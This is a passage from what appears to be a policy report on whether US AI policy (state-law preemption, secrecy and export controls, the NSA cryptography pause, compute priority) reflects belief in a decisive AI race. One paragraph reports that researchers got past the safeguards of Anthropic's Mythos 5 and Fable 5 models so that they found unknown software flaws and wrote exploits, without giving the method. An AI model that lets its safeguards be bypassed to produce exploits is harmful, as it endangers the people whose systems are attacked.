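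The order deterred few legislatures. Six months later, states were regulating AI more than before, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

### What the state laws cost a frontier developer

The state laws most relevant to a decisive prize are California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December. SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, an amount of computing that only the most expensive models use. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects whistleblowers and allows fines of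 up to $1 million per violation.

New York's governor had the RAISE Act rewritten to resemble SB 53, although it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The act takes effect in January 2027. Neither law requires developers to get the state's approval before training or releasing a model.

Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of what these duties cost, but a high guess can test the race argument. Suppose that complying with SB 53 takes 50 full-time staff at $400,000 each, or $20 million a year. One bill in Congress defines a "very large" frontier developer partly as one that spends at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. For a company just above that line, $20 million is 0.6 percent of annual spending, or about two days of spending. If ten states each required a completely separate team, the ten teams together would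 cost about 22 days of spending. A developer that spends $30 billion a year could pay for all ten with less than two and a half days of spending.

The assumption of ten separate teams is also far too pessimistic, because a company can send much the same safety plan to California and New York. A delay of two days a year is small compared with the three-month gap between leader and follower in Gan's model. The real delay might be longer if engineers had to stop work to answer regulators, or shorter if the reports helped a company catch a fault before it caused an expensive accident.

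Supporters of preemption can reply that more state laws will follow SB 53. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a count by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. A future law might make developers liable for whatever their users do, or require a licence for each new model, which could slow a laboratory by months. Preemption would guard against such a law. This is a better argument than the one about existing compliance costs, but it supports a narrow ban on state licensing of frontier models more than it supports lawsuits over discrimination and nude images.

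The patchwork of state laws is probably a heavier burden for smaller companies. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, pointed out that some states make online services verify users' ages while others restrict the personal information needed to do it. Schruers warned that small firms might withdraw from some states. That would hurt their customers and economic growth, but these firms are not the ones racing to build the first superhuman AI.

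CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. If the government collects 17 or 18 cents of each extra dollar of output, raising that much revenue would require about $3.2 trillion in extra output over the decade, or around 1 percent more. The estimate depends on the trade group's own assumptions about how much state laws delay adoption, and those laws would have to reduce output by a remarkably large amount for it to be right.

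CCIA's $600 billion estimate measures only ordinary benefits, which matters more for judging what governments believe than whether the figure is accurate. Suppose the true figure is one hundredth as large, $6 billion, and that preemption would also raise the country's chance of winning a decisive prize by one hundredth of a percentage point. To a government that values the prize at $30 trillion, that extra chance is worth $3 billion, half as much as the ordinary benefits. A politician who accepts anything close to CCIA's estimate therefore has ample reason to support preemption without considering a permanent lead over China.

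### The rising price of a federal standard

By 2026, supporters of preemption had to offer federal rules in return. On June 4, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the ten-year moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of the leading laboratories twice a year. Trahan's office also offered state attorneys general a role in enforcing the federal rules (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026)).

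The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, described the draft as a true bipartisan compromise, "which means that everyone hates it". House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, complained that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, was among 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter against the freeze.

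After seven weeks of feedback, the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reports. States could still protect children, regulate the companies and people who use AI, and enforce their general laws. The sponsors aimed the ban at SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

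The FRONTIER Act would impose stricter duties than the state ones it would replace. It would require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year, which SB 53 does not, and the very largest would also have to give a licensed outside organisation continuous access to their records. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could suspend its development for 90 days and renew the order on a new finding.

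Someone who supported preemption only to make American laboratories faster would not want this trade. In Gan's model, ninety days would use up the leader's whole lead. The sponsors could still believe in a decisive prize if they fear a disaster or think the country is safely ahead, but they describe a more ordinary contest. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes Obernolte on remaining "the global leader in AI" and Trahan on the innovation that "keeps America competitive". Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the bill, said that staying ahead of the country's adversaries required both innovation and guardrails, so she accepts that there is a race but denies that safety rules would lose it.

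The narrower bill won over some critics. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", Capitol Releases reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that state laws would lose their force at once while the market for outside auditors would take years to develop, and that the preemption clause had no end date.

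Trahan conceded still more on November 19, two weeks after Democrats won control of the next House. Her revised summary changed the federal standard from a ceiling to a floor, so more protective state laws would survive. That removes most of what the technology industry wanted, because developers would still have to follow the strictest state's law. The change would also create new legal disputes over which of two different laws protects people more.

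Senators have been negotiating a similar exchange. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would override state AI laws, but would also give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Two weeks later, the talks between Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed any general preemption of state AI laws, and Trahan had not released the full text of her revised bill.

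### Support that doesn't depend on the race

People had reasons to want one national standard long before anyone worried about Chinese AI. Congress has overridden state rules on airline fares, medical devices and nutrition labels because companies sell the same product across the country. The European Union has moved to delay parts of its AI Act to stay competitive, although few Europeans expect to win a decisive prize.

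Preemption also has a democratic argument in its favor. If a developer has to train one model for the whole country, the strictest large state effectively sets the rules for everyone, and people in Texas can't vote out legislators in California. The White House relied on this idea in March 2026 when it called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" and proposed that only Congress should regulate it. The courts have not been very receptive to the constitutional version of this argument. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. Congress can still preempt state AI laws after that ruling, but the Justice Department will find it harder to defeat them in court without an act of Congress.

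EPIC's president, Alan Butler, accepts that a national law could bring consistency. He wants Congress to adopt the strongest protections that states have tried and let courts resolve direct conflicts. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government and keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states. He objects even to a temporary freeze, since "three years is a lifetime in AI". Anyone who expects a takeoff within three years should find that objection persuasive, because the freeze would cover the whole period in which new dangers were most likely to appear.

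Campaign money gives politicians another reason to take sides. Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns for a single national standard, launched in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The commitments would cover five years of SB 53 compliance at the generous rate assumed above, so the donors presumably fear stricter laws later or want allies in Congress for other reasons. But the industry is divided. In February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave $20 million to a group that supports stronger safeguards.

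The administration's best claim to have sacrificed something for the race comes from Utah, a state Republicans control. Fiefia's bill there, HB 286, would have required developers above the same 10^26 threshold to produce safety plans, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. It passed a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's Republican leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The administration was willing to annoy members of its own party to defend frontier developers.

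But the sacrifice was small, and so was the likely benefit to the race, since the largest developers already had to do most of the same things in California. The bill also included a child protection plan for popular chatbots, a subject that Trump had promised to leave to the states. The White House may have worried that a law from a conservative state would make it harder to portray AI regulation as a left-wing project. Despite the quarrel, Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in the June Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

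## Classification and secrecy

The state laws that the Trump administration wants to override make AI companies tell the public more about their models. A government that believed in a decisive prize would also worry about what those companies reveal to foreign rivals. It would want them to keep their best methods out of journals, vet their staff and guard their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. Requiring these precautions would cost the treasury little. But Congress and past presidents designed most American secrecy law for weapons and spies, and it covers private AI only partly.

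### What secrecy law can reach

Classification is the most familiar secrecy tool, but it covers little privately funded AI work. Officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, such as a model that a company trains on intelligence data under a defence contract, or the results when the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, tests a commercial model. They can't classify a training method that a company developed with its own money.

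The Atomic Energy Act goes much further, making information about the design of nuclear weapons "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out alone. In 1979 the government used the Act to get a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but dropped the case after other publications printed similar material. A chatbot's answer might contain Restricted Data if it described a working bomb, but the Act doesn't cover the design of the chatbot. Congress passed the original Act in 1946, a year after the first atomic bombs, and has passed nothing comparable for AI.

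The patent office can also order private inventors to keep an invention secret if a defence agency advises that it would endanger national security. In 1978, at the NSA's request, the office issued such an order to George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had designed a cipher device. It lifted the order within months after a public outcry. But these orders apply only to patent applications, and AI companies usually keep their most valuable training methods secret instead of patenting them.

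Export controls are the best fit for private AI because they cover technical knowledge as well as goods. Showing controlled technology to a foreign employee in California counts as exporting it to that employee's home country, so the government can use export law to restrict who works on a project. The main gap is that the controls generally exempt published information, so a company may need a licence to send its weights to a foreign customer but not to post them online.

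### Guarding the weights

Biden's AI Diffusion Rule came closest to what a believer in the prize would want. It would have required licences to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if their developers kept those weights private. Trump's officials never enforced that control and later abolished it. This is only moderate evidence against a belief in the prize, because companies already try to keep valuable weights from competitors, and the control would mainly have affected which foreign data centres those companies could use.

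Theft is the bigger danger, and the federal government has mostly left companies to prevent it. In June, Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directed officials to design a voluntary scheme for reviewing new models. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other partners. The order also rules out using the scheme as a basis for compulsory licensing. California's SB 53, however, requires large developers to explain how they secure unreleased weights.

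Officials showed companies the finished scheme in August. During the review, developers would store the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it and limit their own employees' access, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A government that believed in a decisive AI prize would want precautions like these, but it would want them to last longer than a month and to cover every leading developer.

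Companies have their own reasons to prevent theft, but if a stolen model led the United States to lose a decisive prize, the country would lose far more than the developer. Suppose officials see a 5 percent chance that a rival will steal a leading model, and think the theft would lower the country's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. Compulsory security rules that halved the risk of theft would then raise the chance of winning by half a percentage point. If officials refuse such rules because of a felt cost of $10 billion, net of ordinary benefits, they value the prize at no more than $2 trillion.

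But heavy security also slows research. Engineers who need permission for every experiment run fewer of them, and a laboratory that can't hire foreigners loses some of its best people. An official who thinks these delays would lower the odds of winning by half a point has no reason to impose the rules, however much the prize is worth. Those would be reasonable grounds for restraint, but they don't explain why the government hasn't required even precautions that would cause little delay, such as logging access to the weights all year.

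### Open-weight models

The Action Plan's encouragement of open-weight models is harder to reconcile with a belief in the prize, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Trump's officials have largely kept to that policy. In June the White House told national security agencies to adapt the best open-source technology as well as commercial products. The August review scheme covers only closed models, and its text rules out any reading that would restrict open models after release. But Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering adding open-weight models to the scheme.

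Encouraging American companies to release weaker models gives away little if they keep their strongest ones closed. Chinese developers also release capable open models, and Fortune (2026) describes those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot as uncomfortably close to the American frontier. Withholding an American model that is no better than a free Chinese one would gain nothing, and releasing it might win users back. Encouraging a company to release the best model in the world would be much stronger evidence that the government doesn't believe in a decisive AI prize.

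The exemption still lets a developer with a dangerous new model avoid the review by releasing the weights, which is the least reversible thing it could do. Officials whose main fear was that a rival would obtain a frontier model would have started with that case. The scheme also can't restrain Chinese laboratories, because it depends on companies that want Washington's goodwill, as a source told Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

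### The controls on Mythos and Fable

On June 12, 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order that ruled out compulsory licensing for releases, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about its most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had just come out. The letter required a licence before any foreign person could use them. The requirement applied worldwide and included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

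Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why the letter surprised lawyers. Commerce had never before treated an AI model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export if the software stays where it is. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

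At first sight, the letter is what a believer in the prize would send. It singled out the most capable models, ended all of an American company's sales of them, and kept foreign rivals from using them to speed up their own research. It also came from a cabinet member, so bureaucratic routine is unlikely to explain it. S&P Global (2026) reports that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and didn't need to.

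But alarm about hacking prompted the letter. According to public reports that Mayer Brown cites, another American company told officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, which let users make the models find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restriction on June 26 and withdrew the controls on both models on June 30. He cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

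Eighteen days is a reasonable time to deal with a faulty safeguard, but a restriction that short makes little sense as a way to protect a permanent lead, since the models would have been just as useful to Chinese AI researchers in July. The administration was also on poor terms with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already blacklisted, so officials may have been less reluctant than usual to hurt the company. But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first.

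### Learning from a model's answers

A rival can learn a lot from a model without seeing its weights. In distillation, developers ask a strong model many questions and train their own model on the answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about Chinese attempts to do this in spring 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). On September 8, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

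An advisory warns companies and embarrasses the firms it names, but it doesn't forbid anything. Publishing it may have annoyed Beijing during trade talks, but that is a minor drawback, and it had ordinary commercial benefits because American companies lose customers when a cheaper rival copies their work. Governments also complain about stolen films and drug patents without expecting either industry to make a country permanently dominant. A government that believed in the prize and thought distillation was closing the gap would probably go further, for example by making American companies verify who their heaviest users are. The companies would lose some business, but the government would spend almost nothing.

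### The pause in cryptography research

The most secretive intervention so far concerns encryption, which protects bank transfers, private messages and state secrets. While testing unreleased models in the months before December 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some widely used encryption and reported them to the government. The NSA then asked companies to pause such research, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic complied, according to two unnamed people in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One of them said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. VandeHei is less sure that every company complied in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026), and the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published with OpenAI on December 5 does not mention a pause.

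The NSA is also considering rules that would give it a first look at any significant finding and require security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive work on cryptography. Companies would then have to seek exemptions for foreign experts or keep them off the research. Some foreign cryptographers fear that the government will classify their discoveries and forbid them to read their own work, according to Geo News. It is unclear how the NSA would enforce such rules on private researchers.

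Someone who believed in the prize would want restricted publication, vetted staff and a government veto over research for frontier AI in general, but here these measures apply to only one branch of mathematics. The pause didn't stop the companies from building stronger models. As late as July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described new attacks on two encryption methods, neither of which threatened systems in use. By the autumn, the findings affected encryption that people rely on.

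The NSA has also long been interested in this subject. It was behind the secrecy order on Davida's device in 1978, and in the 1990s the government tried and failed to keep strong encryption programs from spreading abroad. An agency with that history would probably have asked for a pause even if it thought AI was merely a useful technology, so the likelihood ratio for the request is close to 1.

On December 2 the NSA publicly urged organisations to switch immediately to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption that uses different mathematics and does not share the older methods' weaknesses. A state that could secretly read every rival's messages would have an enormous advantage, which might be a decisive prize in itself. But if the NSA had mainly wanted to exploit the discovery, it would have kept quiet so that foreign governments went on using the weak methods. VandeHei reports that some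 intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption, a specific harm that shrinks as people replace those methods.

One of the unnamed sources told Reuters, whose report Geo News carried, that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. But the president may have felt little pressure from this. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the government was right to make such decisions about encryption, so at least one of the most affected companies was not threatening a fight.

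Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, objects that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries, according to a summary of her argument in the companies' statement. Cryptographers come to trust a method when many people have tried and failed to break it. If honest researchers stop trying, users learn about a weakness later and attackers may find it first.

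The companies' experience supports this view, because two of them found weaknesses independently within a few months. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing their own encryption in the first half of 2027, and many organisations will be slower. If Chinese laboratories are 90 days behind, they could make the same discoveries before then, whatever American companies do. The NSA's best reply is that a pause at least avoids creating more results for spies to steal. Chinese laboratories could also be further behind in code-breaking than in general ability, because code-breaking may need more computing power than they can spare.

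Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". If the same is true of the ideas used to build AI, secrecy can only delay a rival, and a decisive prize would have to depend on something harder to copy, such as chips.

### Secret reviews and the Super Intelligence Force

The cryptography request is part of a wider practice of regulating AI in private. The NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models" under the June order, and both its tests and the threshold are classified. The rules of the voluntary scheme are unclassified, but an official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said this didn't oblige the White House to broadcast them. A month after the August meeting, Axios reported that officials there had not let company representatives scan or photograph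 the document. VandeHei says the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them.

Classifying the tests makes sense because a hacker could use a detailed account of them as a guide. The administration's reason for hiding the rest is less clear. It may not want to admit that it regulates AI heavily after promising industry that it wouldn't.

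In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of AI policy. Clayton leads the new Super Intelligence Force, whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. A president who expected a contest for permanent superiority might well choose an intelligence chief. VandeHei gives a more practical explanation, that Clayton oversees the NSA, the only federal agency with enough skilled people to test the most advanced models thoroughly.

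Trump said the Force would coordinate the government's efforts to lead in AI, but announced no powers or specific actions, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the Force is also supposed to consult consumers and religious organisations, which would be strange if it were leading a secret race. A president can easily create a task force, and presidents create them for many problems. Evidence of what Trump believes would have to come from the Force's actions, many of which may be secret.

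### What a government could hide

A government that believed strongly in the prize would have good reason to hide its efforts, because rivals who learned of a large programme might start their own, steal its results or attack it. A lack of publicly disclosed spending is therefore weaker evidence that a government doesn't believe in the prize than it first seems.

Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 governments believe in the prize. Suppose also that 80 percent of the believers and 5 percent of the others run a large AI programme, and that nobody can hide one. The governments with no visible programme are then 40 believers and 760 others, so seeing no programme lowers the chance of belief from 20 percent to 5. Now suppose that believers hide most of their programmes, so that only 30 percent of believers have a visible one. The governments with no visible programme are then 140 believers and 760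 others, and seeing no programme still lowers the chance of belief, but only to about 16 percent. It is a mistake to treat the lack of a visible programme as a sign of a secret one, because most governments that show no programme don't have one.

Secrecy could hide a serious research programme, but hardly the wartime level of spending that a decisive prize would seem to justify. The US government publishes a single total for its national intelligence programme, about $76 billion in fiscal year 2024, and keeps nearly all the details secret. A programme costing $3 billion a year could be hidden in that total. One costing 1 percent of national output, or about $300 billion a year, would be too large to hide there, even if the Pentagon's other classified accounts were used as well.

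Large computing projects also leave physical traces. The 670,000 H200 chips in the earlier example, at 700 watts each, would draw about 470 megawatts, and servers and cooling would roughly double that. A site using nearly a gigawatt needs substations, transmission lines and either a power plant or a very large grid connection. Satellites can photograph all this, and utilities, builders and neighbours would know about it. An order for $20 billion of chips would be hard to keep secret from suppliers and their competitors.

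Hiring is hard to conceal because the best AI researchers are well known. If dozens of them left their companies, stopped publishing and moved to the same town, colleagues would notice, as the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that papers on nuclear fission had vanished from Western journals.

A government could most easily avoid these traces by using what private companies have already built. If it borrowed part of a commercial data centre and a few hundred of a company's engineers, it would need no new power lines and very little recruitment. Construction and electricity use show how much computing power a country has, but not who is using it or for what. Contracts and the movements of cleared staff would reveal more, but records of these are the easiest for a government to classify.

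Still, secrets shared among several companies tend to come out. VandeHei dates the private talks about encryption to the summer of 2026, and reporters had described the pause by early December. The reviews and the pause also slowed American laboratories, whereas people usually imagine that a secret AI programme would speed them up. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a believer who felt safely ahead might accept the delay. But with Chinese models perhaps 90 days behind, a believer would need a good deal of confidence to feel that safe.

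## Priority access to compute

A government that wanted to borrow part of a commercial data centre would need priority over the customers who already pay for it. Under American law, officials can order suppliers to serve the government first, Congress can make chipmakers offer their products to Americans before foreigners, and agencies can build their own machines or write guaranteed access into contracts. The United States took similar steps to build the atomic bomb, so we can compare its current policies with what it did when it mobilised.

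### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, shortly after North Korea invaded South Korea. Lawmakers wanted defence orders to get scarce steel, aluminium and copper first, as Schadlow explains in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*. The Act lets the president attach a priority rating to a contract, which obliges the supplier to fill that contract before unrated ones. The supplier must also pass the rating on to its own suppliers. Most rated contracts carry the lower of two ratings, DO. The Pentagon reserves the higher rating, DX, for a few programmes such as nuclear missiles.

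Suppose a chipmaker ships 100,000 AI chips a week and has already sold the next 20 weeks' output. An agency that orders 50,000 chips would normally wait more than 20 weeks. With a priority rating, it gets them in half a week, and every other customer waits half a week longer. The agency pays the same price either way.

A rating under the Act binds Nvidia but not the Taiwanese factories that make most of its chips, and a supplier can refuse a rated order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale. A stronger power, allocation, lets officials direct how companies distribute scarce goods. In April 2020 the first Trump administration used it to stop exporters from sending masks and gloves abroad without approval.

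Another part of the Act lets the government demand information from companies, and President Biden relied on it in his October 2023 executive order on AI. Developers had to report the results of their safety tests and any plans to train models with more than 10^26 operations, and owners of very large computing clusters had to disclose the clusters' locations. The order didn't give the government any chips or computing time. A state planning to take over private compute would want to know where it was, but so would an ordinary safety regulator. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

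Trump has since used the Act often for other purposes. In March 2026 he gave the Energy Department power over contract allocation for energy, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play*. In April he declared grid equipment, natural gas and coal supply chains essential to national defence. Foley & Lardner's *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy* notes that these declarations make federal support possible but do not directly require companies to do anything. He invoked the Act for munitions in June and, according to Jeyaretnam (2026) in *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, for oil production in October. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries.

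By early December 2026, there was no public report of a priority rating meant to put the government or a chosen developer first in line for AI chips. Some Pentagon computers used for AI have probably carried the routine DO rating. Officials came closest to a bolder use of the Act in November, when Jensen Huang had briefly left Nvidia. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and others considered using it to reinstate him, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*. The Act doesn't let a president choose a company's chief executive, but one official said the government could use it to force Nvidia to shift production.

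The president has invoked the Act for oil and coal, so he is clearly willing to use it, and the Energy Department, which runs some of the government's largest computers, already has procedures for assigning ratings. The lack of a rating for AI chips is therefore some evidence against a belief in a decisive prize. The evidence would be stronger if agencies were waiting a long time for chips, because a rating helps only a buyer who would otherwise have to wait. An agency that wants a few thousand chips can usually just buy them.

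### What mobilisation looked like in 1942

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, combined nearly every policy this report covers. In June 1942 President Roosevelt approved a plan that cost less than $100 million. The project's priority rating was then AA-3, too low to get scarce materials ahead of ship and tank builders.

Leslie Groves, the army engineer who took charge in September, brought Donald Nelson, the head of the War Production Board, a letter to sign that would let the project use AAA, the highest priority rating. In his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), Groves recalls that Nelson refused until Groves threatened to advise the president to abandon the project. Even then, the AAA rating was for emergencies. Vincent Jones's official army history, *Manhattan* (1985), records that the project did not get AA-1, the next rating down, for its routine orders until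 July 1944.

The project also needed huge electromagnets to separate uranium isotopes at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The war had made copper scarce, so the Treasury lent about 14,700 tons of silver for the windings. The silver was worth about $300 million at 71 cents an ounce, the price Congress had set for newly mined American silver. The Treasury got nearly all of it back, the last of it in 1970, so the loan cost very little.

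Spending rose along with these privileges. According to F. G. Gosling's history for the Energy Department, Roosevelt approved a much larger programme in December 1942, with about half a billion dollars of it already itemised. By the end of 1945 the project had spent about $1.9 billion, according to *The New World* (1962), the Atomic Energy Commission's official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson. The Congressional Research Service puts the project's peak annual cost at about 0.4 percent of national output, which today would be roughly $120 billion. Officials hid the money in general army appropriations and did not tell House leaders its purpose until February 1944.

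These figures suggest what a determined government does, but they don't show that it believed in a decisive prize. Roosevelt's advisers feared that Germany would get the bomb first, and winning the war was reason enough to spend so much. The project's leaders disagreed about how long an American monopoly would last. Groves thought it might last up to 20 years, but Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the project's senior scientific administrators, warned in September 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four. A government can therefore mobilise fully for an advantage that some of its leaders expect to be temporary.

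The comparison also has a more serious weakness. In 1942 the government had to pay for the plutonium plants because nobody else wanted to buy plutonium. The chemical company DuPont built and ran them for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. AI companies have customers and investors who pay for data centres, so even a president who believed in a decisive prize might not need a budget on that scale.

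That is a better excuse for a small budget than for the absence of priority ratings. A government can attach a rating to a private company's order if the order serves an approved defence programme. It could use this power to put a leading AI company's orders for transformers and chips ahead of everyone else's. The company would pay for them, so the government could grant the kind of priority the Manhattan Project had without spending as much. The main drawback for the president would be the anger of the companies that had to wait.

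### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025, Trump signed an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, for a national effort to speed up science with AI, which it described as comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The order required the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform, train AI models on them and use the results in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and materials. The department had 270 days to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one problem.

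The order provided no new money and made the work depend on available appropriations. In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million in investments for the mission and agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. That is about 0.3% of the $120 billion a year that would match the Manhattan Project's peak. The figure excludes the national laboratories' existing budgets, but even several billion dollars more would leave the total far below $120 billion.

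Partnerships with companies provide much of the new hardware. In October 2025 the department announced Solstice, a system with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. It also announced a $1 billion partnership with the chipmaker AMD for two machines at Oak Ridge. Under the AMD deal, the companies supply the capital and the machines, which the department hosts. The government pays much less than the full price this way, but it has to share the computing power with the companies.

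The government's share of AI computing has been shrinking for years. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI found that companies' share of the computing power in their dataset rose from about 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. The leading American government machine, El Capitan, had about 22 percent of the AI performance of Colossus, the largest private one. The dataset covers only a fraction of the world's AI computers and may omit secret government machines.

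Solstice will not reverse this trend. At about 2,000 watts per chip, including servers and cooling, the whole system needs about 0.2 gigawatts, a fortieth of the capacity that OpenAI has leased at Portsmouth. Genesis aims at scientific discovery rather than at building the most capable AI model first. A government that saw AI as a very useful research tool would probably do much the same, so the likelihood ratio for belief in a decisive prize is close to 1, even though the order compares the mission to the atomic bomb.

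The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) proposed using the Defense Production Act to buy AI chips for a government-owned cloud that researchers and agencies could use. In *Securing the Stack*, the American Security Project (2026) called continuity of compute a national security priority because agencies increasingly rely on AI systems that act without human oversight. The case for either would hold even if AI offered no decisive prize.

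### American buyers first

Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act would have given priority to American buyers in general rather than to the government. It would have required chipmakers to give American customers the first chance to buy advanced AI chips before exporting them to China and other countries of concern. Sellers would have had to certify that they had no backlog of American orders and were not offering foreign buyers better terms. The Senate included the measure in its version of the defence bill in October 2025.

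The rule would have cost the treasury almost nothing and applied to the most powerful chips, so a government that believed in a decisive prize should have favored it. But White House officials lobbied against it, and Congress left it out of the final bill that December. Nvidia said it never delayed American customers' orders to serve foreign ones. If that was true, the rule would have had little effect on who led in AI, and a president who believed in the prize could still have opposed it.

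A month later, the Commerce Department accepted the principle of serving Americans first in its rule on H200 exports, but as a condition for selling more chips to China. The GAIN AI Act would not have been ideal for an AI race either. It gave an American bank the same priority as a leading AI laboratory, and it offered cloud companies a commercial advantage over foreign rivals. Amazon and Microsoft reportedly supported the bill.

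### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Computing power is of limited use without a model to run on it. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how this relationship broke down. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, since Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude or switch the model off.

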